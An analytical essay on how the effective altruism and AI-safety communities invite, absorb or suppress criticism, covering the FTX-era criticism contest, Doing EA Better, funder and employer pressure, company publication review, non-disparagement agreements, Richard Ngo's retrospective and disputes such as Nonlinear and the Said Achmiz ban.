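The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange. One entrant, writing as Sven Rone, argued that effective altruists had a conflict of interest when they discussed Bankman-Fried. Rone pointed out that 80,000 Hours had covered him very favourably while the movement was taking his money, and thought EA was failing to notice how donors might influence its opinions. The entry won nothing, though one judge listed it among those that deserved attention. A reader commenting on the announcement of the winners asked why effective altruists weren't more curious about whether any of Bankman-Fried's fortune came from fees on scams, and promised to apologise if there was a good explanation. FTX collapsed weeks after the contest ended.

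Rone did not predict the fraud, and a prize that autumn would have come too late to prevent it. One commenter later argued that the danger must have been hard to see, because apparently nobody used the Future Fund's own open competition for project ideas to propose an investigation of FTX. But few people will ask a donor for money to investigate the donor, even if they have doubts.

Effective altruists could also have prepared for trouble without detecting fraud. Another commenter observed that billions promised by a three-year-old crypto company might easily fail to arrive. Charities could have kept larger reserves, found other donors, or made fewer commitments that depended on the money, all of which would have been sensible even if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

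### Ten anonymous effective altruists

In January 2023, about ten people published *Doing EA Better* on the EA Forum, staying anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding. They had written most of its 20,000 words before FTX collapsed. Most of them worked on existential risk, and they wrote as committed effective altruists.

The authors described EA as centralised in practice, despite being decentralised in theory. Open Philanthropy controlled most of the money, the same few people sat on many boards, and members had no way to remove any of them. As an example, they cited how Will MacAskill, a philosopher and prominent leader of the movement, tried to broker a deal between Bankman-Fried and Elon Musk over the purchase of Twitter. The authors thought MacAskill's intentions were good, but objected that two people had apparently decided alone on a deal that could have used up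 much of the money Bankman-Fried had promised to EA.

Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 to join Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to lead. Less than two years later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, and by January 2023 its grants to MIRI totalled more than $14 million. The authors accused nobody of malpractice, but thought that such a revolving door was unhealthy in any movement. The same events can look like a critic and an organisation learning from each other, or like a small network absorbing its critics. The hiring and the grants fit both descriptions, so choosing between them requires examining whether the reasons for the grants were good.

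The authors also thought that EA's priorities matched its donors' interests "suspiciously well", because people who made fortunes in computing tend to find AI the most interesting threat and have little reason to support workplace democracy or wealth redistribution. They accepted that the priorities might still be right, and several worked on AI risk themselves. They also complained that effective altruists ignored whole disciplines that study disasters and the future, and relied on blog posts by insiders with little relevant training.

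Their long list of reforms came with deadlines. They wanted every user of the EA Forum to have an equal vote within three months, since the votes of some established users counted up to 16 times as much as others'. They wanted institutions to protect whistleblowers within six months, arrange independent audits within a year and become democratic within three years. The largest funders were also to split into smaller ones within three years, and organisations were to halve their reliance on EA funders and tech billionaires within five.

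John Halstead, a researcher in the movement, replied at length. He thought the reforms would turn EA into another left-wing environmental movement, and that the authors were using FTX to promote changes unrelated to it. He also asked who would vote. If effective altruists chose how to spend Open Philanthropy's roughly $10 billion, he argued, many other people would want a say, and it would be undemocratic to exclude them. Money for preventing pandemics and for farm animals might then fall almost to nothing. But he agreed that EA needed much better protection against rich people becoming its spokespeople or deciding too much of what it does.

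Halstead's question about voters is a good objection to a vote on the whole budget, but a weaker one to the small experiments the authors also proposed, such as letting randomly chosen members review the decisions of one committee. On openness, Halstead said that he had published a fundamental criticism of GiveWell and that people had rewarded him for it. The authors answered that a well-known researcher whose views were close to the movement's was in a poor position to judge. They added that fear keeps criticism unpublished, so there would be few examples to point to. That may be true, but there would also be few examples if the problem were small. The authors did concede that they had overstated the evidence that every kind of diversity helps a group to think.

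By 2026 the movement had changed in some of the ways they wanted. In December 2023 Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, announced that its projects would become separate organisations. This addresses part of the complaint about a few people running everything, though FTX's collapse gave the charity strong reasons to do it even without the essay. The largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, did not split up. In April 2025 members were still arguing about whether to elect some of the movement's leaders, and an EA Forum user polled them on the question. The deadline for reducing dependence on EA funders and billionaires falls in January 2028.

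Leaders may have taken a demand seriously even if they didn't meet it. Some of the proposals may have been bad, and the authors expected that some wouldn't work. Their fairer complaint is that leaders had turned down even small experiments in collective decision-making with little explanation. Unless someone explains why leaders rejected a proposal, critics can't tell whether they took it seriously.

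### Which criticism is easy to welcome

The physicist Michael Nielsen won one of the contest's $5,000 prizes for an essay describing a habit he called "EA judo". When a critic shows that effective altruists are doing something badly, effective altruists reply that doing it better would do more good, and that the critic has therefore made a case for EA. Several judges found the phrase useful and kept repeating it.

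The logic of this reply holds if EA is only the question of how to do the most good, because every sound argument about the answer then belongs to EA. But EA is also a set of organisations with staff and budgets, which can agree with an argument and then carry on as before. *Doing EA Better* invites the reply because its title presents its criticism as a way to improve EA. Other criticism is much harder to absorb. Mowshowitz doubts that "do the most good" is the right way to think about what is good, and an organisation can't address that doubt by doing its current work more efficiently.

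That essay, like Mowshowitz, argued that EA welcomes shallow criticism and resists the deep kind. On this view, a suggestion to rate some programme 12% higher gets a friendly hearing, while an attack on a basic belief or a prominent person does not. Scott Alexander argued nearly the opposite in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*. He thought people happily applaud a sweeping attack on their whole field because it demands nothing of anyone in particular, but resist a specific claim that they have made a mistake. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he wrote the essay because he knew someone would argue that organisations accept specific criticism to fend off the deeper kind, and Mowshowitz then more or less did.

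Alexander is right that specific criticism hurts. *Select Challenges with Criticism and Evaluation Around EA* observes that many people and organisations hate it and that evaluators don't want to harm anyone. It adds that by insisting on complete candour, a community would lose some of the people it wants to work with. Yet the contest paid more than half of its prize money for criticism of particular organisations' work, and GiveWell accepted a specific correction without much fuss.

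The breadth of a criticism probably matters less than how much someone would lose by accepting it. GiveWell could change its deworming estimate without becoming a different organisation, and donors trust it partly because it admits mistakes. *Doing EA Better* was extremely broad, but it asked powerful people to give up power by a certain date, so it was not the sort of sweeping attack that Alexander says people enjoy. Questions about Bankman-Fried's business were very specific, and an honest answer could have cost dozens of projects their funding. Alexander and Mowshowitz have each noticed a kind of criticism that is easy to accept, and organisations can welcome both kinds while avoiding criticism that would require larger sacrifices.

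### Telling a response from a display

Holding contests, thanking critics and upvoting them are not much evidence that a community is responsive, because one that only wanted to look open would do the same. A changed decision is better evidence, especially if the organisation had not already planned the change and the people in charge had something to lose by it. GiveWell's correction meets most of this standard, while the Singularity Institute's reforms meet less of it because many were already under way.

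Organisations could make this easier to judge by saying in advance what would change their minds. *Doing EA Better* proposed that when they commission research, they should first publish how they would respond to each possible conclusion. Open Philanthropy took a step towards this in 2023, when it invited challenges to its views on how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it received 135 entries. The winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. When a reader on the EA Forum asked how much less worried Open Philanthropy now was, Schukraft replied that the entries hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". That answer was honest and more useful than a general statement of gratitude, but it would have been more useful still if it had explained which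 arguments failed to persuade the judges and why.

The choice of judges and critics matters too. Nielsen suggested a second panel of people strongly opposed to EA, and suspected that they would choose different winners. If they did, effective altruists could see which criticisms their own judges tended to miss. In *Transcript of a Twitter Discussion on EA from June 2022* (2022), one commenter proposed testing the contest by whether it gave $100,000 to Benquo, a prominent critic of EA. As another commenter said, that seems too much to ask of any contest. But the discussion also included a good argument for rewarding old criticism, which is that people who write to the judges' timetable are more likely to share the judges' assumptions. The contest accepted nothing written before 25 March 2022. A prize for the best ignored warning from five years ago would encourage people to say things their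 colleagues don't yet want to hear.

The contest did include one good way to follow up on criticism. Nuño Sempere won $1,000 for a critique he had sent privately to the organisation it criticised, and the organisers agreed that keeping it private would probably do more good. They encouraged him to report within 12 months on how the organisation had responded, or to publish the critique if the organisation hadn't addressed its main claims.

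## Who can afford to criticise funders and employers

A contest pays people to find fault, but people usually have a financial incentive to keep quiet. Many people who work on AI risk get their salary from one large funder, a handful of smaller ones, or the companies they worry about. These organisations also make many of the field's most important decisions. Their staff and grantees, who are often the first to notice a mistake, have the most to lose by mentioning it.

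### One large funder and a few companies

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor. Before the name change, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, estimated that the whole field spent about $400 million a year. He put Open Philanthropy's grants for technical research at around $50 million, and said it also paid for a great deal of training and policy work. The other main source of money and jobs was the AI companies.

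Smaller funders can support groups that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, has turned down. They include Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. But organisations that need to be independent of Open Philanthropy take much of this money. METR and the Alignment Research Center mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's grants because of conflicts of interest. Habryka complained that they therefore absorbed a very large share of what everyone else gave, which left other groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

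The same donors also fund people entering the field. Transformer reports that a small, close-knit group of EA-aligned funders pays for much of the training of alignment researchers, including the MATS and ARENA programmes, while US federal agencies have shown little interest in the subject. Universities offer more freedom, but the average computer science doctoral student earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

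New donors may not change this much. One LessWrong commenter imagined Anthropic giving away $5 billion next year, and predicted that the money would go to people who wined and dined the donors or already had status. Such gifts would shift some of the field's dependence from Coefficient Giving to people who own part of an AI company.

### Which groups criticise which

A few months after FTX collapsed, a researcher who had also done some grant-making published an analysis on the EA Forum of who feels able to criticise whom. People felt free to criticise global health charities. GiveWell's founders had not been friends with the people they evaluated, and they wrote mainly about charities they liked, which made the process easier to accept. Public evaluations of organisations working on the long-term future were much rarer, because the likely evaluators went to the same conferences as the people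 they would judge. In AI safety, people argued candidly about research directions but were more careful about criticising organisations.

Funders made people most nervous because there were few of them, they seemed to agree with one another, and upsetting one could feel like being banned for life from senior jobs in the movement. One researcher knew and respected many of the funders but was still nervous around them. Newcomers and anonymous writers made most of the loud complaints about EA's leaders. They had less to lose but also tended to know less about how the leaders made decisions.

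Even a small risk can stop people from criticising their funders or employers. The researcher asked whether honestly criticising your managers is worth a 3% chance that they will resent it, which you may never find out. For someone living on a $150,000 grant, a 3% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $4,500, while most of the benefit of a useful criticism goes to other people.

Funders also avoid criticising grantees in public, because they would look like bullies, whereas a researcher who attacks a funder may look brave. Instead, they usually just decline to fund projects they think badly of, and outsiders can't tell whether the project was poor, the budget was short or somebody took offence. The Long-Term Future Fund was an exception because it published its reasoning about the projects it funded. One researcher thought it was disastrous for trust when leaders struggle to answer critics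 publicly but can act against them privately.

Not everyone agreed that there was a problem. One reader of a draft doubted that discomfort mattered at all. One critic, who writes the blog Ineffective Altruism, reported that effective altruists read the criticisms closely, often invited the critic to speak, and reacted more openly than many other educated communities. Another critic found criticising the movement deeply uncomfortable, and knew many people who doubted longtermism but had decided that it wasn't smart to say so. This critic suggested that leaders hear frank disagreement from colleagues who share most of their views, and then assume that everyone feels equally free to disagree.

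An official invitation to complain doesn't show that people trust it. One researcher had known several group houses whose policies asked victims of sexual abuse to speak up. Few did, so many of the houses assumed that all was well, but the researcher later learned of serious incidents. People can also be more afraid than they need to be. A LessWrong commenter suspected that junior AI-safety researchers rush into experiments because they think a mentor or grant-maker would object if they spent six weeks working out why the research was worth doing, but guessed that most mentors and grant-makers would be pleased.

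### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

Habryka made the most detailed accusation that Open Philanthropy penalised outspoken people. He wrote on LessWrong that anyone who wanted its grants for work on the long-term future had to avoid seeming weird, controversial or likely to become an opponent. He said Open Philanthropy would never state these conditions, but people who failed to infer them would get less and less money. He thought grantees could criticise OpenAI fairly safely, because Open Philanthropy's relationship with it had already broken down, but that telling Anthropic to stop was riskier than mixing criticism with praise.

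His main evidence was a list of groups and people that he thought could no longer get grants for the work they considered most important. The list included MIRI, his own organisation, and thirteen people who had helped create or shape the field. He also said that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre, because Dustin Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. He said that when Open Philanthropy announced its withdrawal from some cause areas, it had in practice blacklisted organisations associated with certain ideas, however good their other work was.

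Habryka called this speculation about motives people had reason to hide, but he was confident of the broad pattern. He also listed exceptions, including two organisations he admired that had received grants fairly recently, and noted that Open Philanthropy had funded almost everyone on his list in 2022, directly or indirectly. Another commenter was less bothered by a funder playing politics, but said Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. This commenter thought its staff had considered the people behind these efforts too inexperienced. The commenter also thought that the blocking had since eased and that the funder had done important good.

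Many of the refusals have a more ordinary explanation. One reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had only two grant-makers for technical AI safety and didn't fund many such projects of any kind. Moskovitz has said that grants use up his attention and reputation as well as his money, which is a reason to drop a controversial group even if nobody wants to punish it. Buck Shlegeris, head of the research group Redwood Research, later said that he had never felt pressure from Open Philanthropy's AI staff to play down his concerns, and that they had been reasonably honest about their own. Habryka answered that hardly any of the people Shlegeris had in mind still worked there, and that the complaint fitted the current leaders better.

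The list is decent evidence that the funder's tastes changed, but weak evidence that it punished people for speaking out. Many of the people on it are outspoken and also do unusual research, and a grant-maker might have rejected them for either reason. To show punishment, someone would have to compare applicants who did similar work but differed in how much they criticised the funder, or show what staff wrote when they turned people down. But applicants who believe that controversy will lose them a grant will keep quiet even if they are wrong. Open Philanthropy could have reduced that fear by publishing its reasons, including the embarrassing ones, for refusing whole groups of applicants.

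### Friends and employers

Friendship can stop people from criticising a funder or employer even when they don't fear the consequences. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosure warns outsiders about such ties, but it doesn't make writing a harsh review of a housemate easier. People may also sincerely find their friends' reasons more convincing than a stranger would.

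Employees have a more obvious reason for caution. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, a senior manager who led mission alignment at OpenAI, objected very mildly on X to the subpoenas the company had sent to non-profits. OpenAI, which Elon Musk was suing, said it wanted to know who was funding opposition to its restructuring. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* quotes Achiam as saying that sending the subpoenas "doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

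Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a 2026 letter called "Pacing The Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The letter is poor evidence that employees feel free to criticise their bosses, because the request was to a government and many of the bosses signed too, including five of Anthropic's seven co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

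### What companies let researchers publish

Company review can change what outsiders learn about AI even when every published sentence is true. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than whether the work was right. He said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish.

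Suppose researchers at a company complete ten studies, five reassuring and five worrying. If reviewers approve 90% of the reassuring studies and 50% of the worrying ones, outsiders will on average see 4.5 reassuring studies and 2.5 worrying ones. About 64% of the studies they see will be reassuring, compared with 50% of those completed. If researchers expect this and start fewer studies that might produce worrying results, the gap will be larger, and nobody will be able to measure it by counting rejected papers.

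A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff gave a similar account in the discussion under *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective by the researcher Richard Ngo. When this person joined in 2018, the company advised researchers who were asked about extinction to call the worry unhelpful science-fiction alarmism, then talk about health or climate. The safety team could publish more only after months of internal argument, and even then the material had to sound positive. The resistance came from middle managers who didn't know enough about the technology, not from the top. Things improved as concern about AI became more respectable, but the former employee still felt too well trained to say much about how the company viewed its rivals.

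Companies have some good reasons to review papers, which may reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in the same discussion that he publishes less than he used to, partly because much of the work is routine or tied to the company's training methods. But he said some of it would make models more commercially valuable, and to publish that he would have to argue with colleagues who worry more about helping competitors. Another company researcher, after appearing on an 80,000 Hours podcast, advised listeners to assume that anyone who represents a large company in public is not fully speaking their mind. The researcher regretted that some listeners might draw wrong conclusions, but thought the risk was worth taking.

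### Promises not to disparage

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them for life from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

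Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and his signature. OpenAI removed the terms, said it would not cancel anyone's equity, and released most former employees from their promises.

Habryka reported soon afterwards that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements that signers could not disclose. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity and had begun removing them in June 2024. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He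 regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this.

Threatening to take away equity that people have already earned is much more coercive than offering them extra money for silence. But keeping the agreement secret does harm in both cases. Outsiders who don't know that a former employee has promised not to criticise a company may take that person's silence as a sign that they left with no complaints, instead of discounting it.

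### Ngo's account of the past decade

Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and then joined OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* he argues that this kind of silence had enormous consequences. Alignment researchers had wanted to improve AI's safety faster than its capabilities. According to Ngo, they instead did much of the work that led to today's chatbots, and their colleagues were too frightened or too charitable to object.

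Much of the history is undisputed. The safety researchers Christiano, Amodei, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Amodei led the expansion of GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed more capable models. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined WebGPT, a project to let a model browse the internet, after hearing that browsing would make the model more honest. One person on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". After moving to DeepMind, Irving helped start its first large language model and led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

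People dispute how much each step mattered. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on good conversations. Ngo disagrees, citing OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred a model trained with human feedback to one more than 100 times larger trained without it. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, thought the smaller model had probably adapted to those particular raters. Ngo also withdrew his charge that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even a paper showing how reliably models improve with size, after readers pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months and that Amodei might have opposed publishing it.

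Ngo's causal claim is harder to test. Pay, prestige and the wish to matter gave researchers reasons to want to believe their work was useful. They judged it by asking what would have happened without it, a question with so many possible answers that they could easily choose a convenient one. Because colleagues seldom challenged these arguments in public, weak ones spread. For example, some people argued that faster AI progress would use up easy improvements now and prevent a more sudden jump later. Ngo says that Altman made this argument to him around 2022, and that he believed it until he heard that Altman wanted to raise huge sums for chip factories, which would make a later jump easier. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying. Altman's plans may have changed, but safety researchers could at least have asked him in public about the contradiction.

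Ngo's own behaviour is the best evidence for the fear. He discovered that he had once strongly downvoted a LessWrong post critical of the AI companies, apparently for fear of alienating OpenAI. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from when Christiano worked there, but says that he himself and most of his colleagues did no better.

It is much less clear that speaking up would have worked. Scott Alexander publicly objected to OpenAI's plans when it was founded, but OpenAI went ahead. According to a reader who went through court documents from Musk's lawsuit, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had cited Alexander's essay to Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, says he told everyone involved in WebGPT that the honesty argument was bad, but they went ahead too. Ngo could answer that a few scattered objections are very different from a community openly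 refusing its approval, and there is no way to test whether that would have worked.

### Replies to Ngo

Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, thinks Ngo blames outside pressure for problems that come from a more general human weakness. MIRI was much less dependent on AI companies and academic approval, but for years it planned to have a small team build a self-improving "Friendly AI". Dai says MIRI published this plan around 2013 and didn't clearly withdraw it until much later, and that a former employee told him it was still recruiting for a serious push towards powerful AI after 2016. On this account, more money for MIRI would have paid for another dangerous strategy. Ngo replied that the plan was likely to fail harmlessly, because MIRI had to solve the theory first and never did.

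This is a strong objection to the idea that independent people will choose well, but it gives little reason to stay silent. If everyone is bad at strategy, powerful people need critics more. Dai himself criticised MIRI's plan when most of LessWrong supported it.

Another reply is that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak. A company can measure whether a model has become more useful and sell the result, but nobody knows how to test whether a method will control a superintelligence. Persuading people that advanced AI will be very powerful also makes some of them want to build it first. On this view, even a brave and honest field might have produced much the same ratio of capabilities progress to safety progress. Ngo advises people who can't find a better strategy to look for an alternative, or else go and sit on a beach.

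Several commenters doubted that the world would be better off if safety researchers had stayed away. They argued that Google, Facebook and Nvidia would still have built AI, perhaps a few years later, and that fewer of the people in charge would have cared about extinction. Marks accepted that much alignment work had sped up commercial AI, but thought Ngo had neglected its benefits. Marks said that current models mostly don't do the harm they could, reason partly in text that people can read, and help with tasks that have no simple right answer. Ngo attributed most of this to luck.

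Ngo also says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because judging that would require the sort of large-scale guesswork he distrusts. He objects to giving great power to people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals. But showing that they achieved the opposite also requires guessing what would have happened without them. One commenter observed that a community can spend some of its effort on other goals without leaving its original goal worse off than if the community had never existed.

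Ngo proposed treating arguments about such hard-to-check alternatives as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown integrity, for example by criticising a boss. The same commenter thought this would require too much conformity and exclude many good strategies. A narrower rule seems better. People who take a controversial job could write down beforehand what would prove them wrong, as Ngo also recommends, so that anyone could check.

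### Who gets rewarded for independence

Jan Kulveit, who works at the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, thinks the field gives people almost no credit for not taking harmful steps. In early 2023, his group saw several obvious ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to reason before answering. The group published nothing about them and continued working on theory. He thinks pursuing them might have made the group larger and its members richer or more famous. Instead, the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026.

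He also pointed out that Kokotajlo became a celebrated critic of OpenAI after working there. Someone wise enough never to join would have lacked the inside knowledge and the audience. Ngo agreed that much of his prestige and money came from OpenAI, and that this should make readers more sceptical of his advice. Habryka objected that the people he knows think much less of someone for having worked at an AI company. That may be true around LessWrong, but journalists and governments usually want to hear from people who have worked at these companies.

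The people who can most easily afford to criticise a company are often those it has already paid well. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says that pressure won't make him less vocal, but that it makes it riskier for younger and less independently wealthy researchers to follow the truth wherever it leads. A fund that paid a year's salary to people who lost a job or grant after criticising an organisation would help these researchers, provided the organisation had no say in who received the money.

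### What anonymity can and can't do

Critics lose little by being anonymous when readers can check their arguments. Readers can confirm an arithmetic mistake in a funder's report, for example, without knowing who found it. Duncan Sabien, an established LessWrong writer, once posted there as "Conor Moreton", and Ngo recalls the experiment as evidence that the site's readers reward many kinds of good writing, whoever the author is.

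Anonymity weakens criticism much more when readers have to take the writer's word. Suppose someone anonymously accuses a grant-maker of threatening them. Readers can't tell whether the writer was present, wants revenge, works for a rival, or is one person pretending to be several. The grant-maker may not be able to reply without knowing which conversation the accusation concerns. Details would make the story more convincing, but in a field this small they may also reveal who wrote it. *Doing EA Better* had to ask readers to trust that its anonymous writers were committed members of the community. A critic who stays anonymous also can't build a reputation for being right.

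A trusted go-between can help with some of this. A journalist can confirm that an unnamed source really worked at a company, although readers then have to trust the journalist. The EA Forum researcher, who also served on a board, saw a big part of that role as collecting information that people weren't comfortable giving to an executive director. The researcher recommended surveys for complaints that many people share. A funder could pay an outside firm to ask current, former and rejected grantees whether they had held back a criticism, and publish the totals. People wouldn't need courage to answer, but the firm would need to reach those who had given up applying.

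## How to criticise an ally

Members of these communities disagree about whether critics should show an organisation their draft before publishing, whether criticism has to be kind or offer a solution, and whether critics may judge a person's character as well as their actions. Rules on these points can prevent unfair attacks, but they also give people ways to delay or dismiss objections they don't want to hear.

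### Showing the organisation a draft

Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who blogs as jefftk, has recommended that critics send organisations a draft before publishing. The organisation can correct a wrong date or budget in minutes, and it can prepare an answer so that readers see both sides at once. Without warning, its staff may have to drop other work to reply, and many people who read the criticism will never see the answer. On this view, the organisation can comment but has no veto, and the critic sets a date and can ignore the comments.

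The main argument against a rule that critics give organisations advance notice is that it makes criticism more work. Most critics are unpaid, and arguing with an organisation's staff over every paragraph can take longer than writing the post. The organisation may also use the time to pressure the critic or the critic's sources. If everyone expects advance notice, people with a small but useful complaint may not bother to raise it.

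Answering critics takes a lot of time too. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, recalls spending "tons of time" on very demanding questions during an EA Forum vote on how to divide donated money among charities. PauseAI US ranked well but received none of the money, although some donors who had read the discussion gave separately. Elmore had hoped the answers would help effective altruists understand the group, but no longer thinks it is worth trying to convince them.

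Critics can share a draft with the organisation they are criticising and still remain anonymous. In 2023 a group writing as "Omega" published long critiques of two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and showed both organisations drafts beforehand. Most of the complaints concerned research, management and spending, which an organisation can discuss without trying to identify the critics. Sharing a draft is much harder when the criticism depends on people who say the organisation mistreated them.

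### The Nonlinear dispute

Nonlinear is a small organisation that supports AI safety projects. In September 2023 Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, published a long post about how Nonlinear had treated two people who had worked for it, whom he called Alice and Chloe. Pace had spent months on the post, and he warned readers at the top that he had looked for negative information and not tried to give a balanced picture. Nonlinear disputed the main accusations.

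Shortly before publishing his post, Pace spoke to Nonlinear's founders for about three hours. They asked for another week to gather evidence, and he refused. One of them, Emerson Spartz, threatened to sue for libel if Pace didn't wait the week, but Pace published anyway. Spencer Greenberg, who knew the founders and had seen a draft, said he had sent Pace screenshots relevant to one of the claims less than two hours before the post went up.

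Pace and his colleagues said the sources feared retaliation and that a delay would give Nonlinear more time to put pressure on them. They saw the libel threat as an example of that pressure. Nonlinear said it had never asked Pace not to publish, only to wait until he saw evidence it already had.

Nonlinear published its full reply in December, with an appendix of more than a hundred pages. Some readers concluded that a week would have made no difference, since the reply had taken three months. A writer known as TracingWoodgrains argued that Pace should have waited, and that effective altruists would never have forgiven a newspaper for treating one of their organisations this way. A week was too short to prepare the whole appendix, but it might have been enough to produce messages and receipts on the few claims that mattered most.

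Readers also remember the dispute differently. On the EA Forum, one reader complained that the community hadn't taken the accusations seriously enough. Another replied that people had honestly been trying to, without starting a witch hunt. The first then conceded that the complaint was "not entirely fair".

How much notice a critic gives an ally should depend on the critic's evidence and how much damage a mistake could do. If a post analyses a charity's published accounts, anyone can check it and the critic can correct it later, so advance notice is a courtesy. If it accuses named people of mistreating their staff, a correction may come too late to help them. The critic should then send the accused the factual claims before publishing, though not necessarily the whole draft, and set a deadline for replying. A week seems reasonable unless someone is in danger. Sources who fear retaliation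 should know about the deadline before they agree to take part, so that the critic doesn't later have to choose between keeping a promise to them and being fair to the accused.

### Criticism that offers no solution

People who ask for "constructive" criticism may want a proposed remedy or just a pleasant tone, and a critic can supply one without the other.

Criticism without a remedy can still be useful. Some rationalists say that LessWrong recognised the danger of covid-19 before most people. One EA Forum user checked the dates and called this "a complete myth". The New York Times reported on 2 February 2020 that many experts expected a pandemic, but the user found no really worried posts on LessWrong until the second half of the month. The site's most prominent post telling people to prepare appeared on 28 February, two days after Canada's health minister had advised people to stock up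 on food and medicine. The user may have chosen unusually alarmed news reports, and a fairer test would compare LessWrong with typical coverage at the time. But readers can check the user's claims, and adding a plan for the next pandemic would not make those claims more accurate.

The same user thinks kindness usually matters more than winning an argument, but also advises people to say plainly when someone's behaviour annoys them and not to hide insults in formal language. That seems right. "I don't understand this paragraph" may disappoint an author, but it is kinder than elaborate politeness that implies the author is a fool.

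Harsh criticism does the most harm when it drives away people who would have contributed. One person on the EA Forum told Elmore they had meant a remark about her fundraising more mildly than it sounded, apologised and struck it out, which took little effort. But when a writer gives up on a forum, nobody sees the posts they would have written.

### LessWrong's ban on Said Achmiz

In August 2025 Habryka banned Said Achmiz from LessWrong for three years. Achmiz had commented there for many years and helped to run GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading the site. He often asked authors for examples or definitions, or told them bluntly that a claim made no sense. In 2023, after a long quarrel between Achmiz and Duncan Sabien, the moderators had limited how often Achmiz could comment. Habryka wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours almost every year for the past seven years trying to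 get Achmiz to comment in a way he thought good for the site.

Habryka complained mostly about the cumulative effect of many comments. Asking "What do you mean by this?" takes a few seconds, but answering it properly can take an hour. Other readers may assume that an unanswered question has no answer, but answering it may lead to another question. According to Habryka, several valued authors had said such exchanges made them less willing to post. He also worried about the opposite problem, a site like LinkedIn where everyone congratulates everyone else.

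Achmiz and his defenders thought asking for examples was one of the most useful things a commenter could do, especially on a site devoted to clear thinking. Authors were free to ignore him. If a post's central term has no clear meaning, readers benefit from finding out, even if the author is unhappy. Some defenders also feared that other blunt critics would take the ban as a warning.

The moderators could tell better than most readers whether people were leaving, because authors complained to them privately. But authors who had benefited from Achmiz's questions had less reason to write to a moderator, and readers he had saved from a bad idea might not have known it. Neither side could count the posts authors never wrote or the mistakes his comments prevented. Moderators could learn more by asking a random sample of authors, including those who left, which comments changed their posts and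 which made them stop writing.

A ban on one person is a blunt way to deal with a problem of unequal effort. Letting authors mark a question as one they don't plan to answer, without having to explain why, would remove some of the pressure. Achmiz's defenders could reply that authors would use this to avoid the best questions. But readers could still see the questions and judge for themselves, and a moderator could act if one commenter asked the same thing under every post.

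### PauseAI breaks with PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US share a name and want the same treaty, but they are separate organisations. Elmore led the first PauseAI protest in the United States in 2023 and founded PauseAI US. Earlier in 2026, the international PauseAI asked effective altruists and rationalists for money, and in one line of its appeal it described PauseAI US as a separate organisation with different leaders and a different approach. One reader, who had been in public disputes with Elmore, said this was not nearly candid enough. A PauseAI employee promised the organisation would say more.

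Around the beginning of September, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, emailed supporters that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". Fournes wrote that PauseAI was happy to point out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which it thought conflicted with its commitment to nonviolence. Fournes also argued that the movement wouldn't win by vilifying people it wanted to bring into discussions. The AI safety community was starting to change its mind about a pause, Fournes thought, and campaigners should make it easy for people to do so. PauseAI said it still looked forward to working with supporters in the United States.

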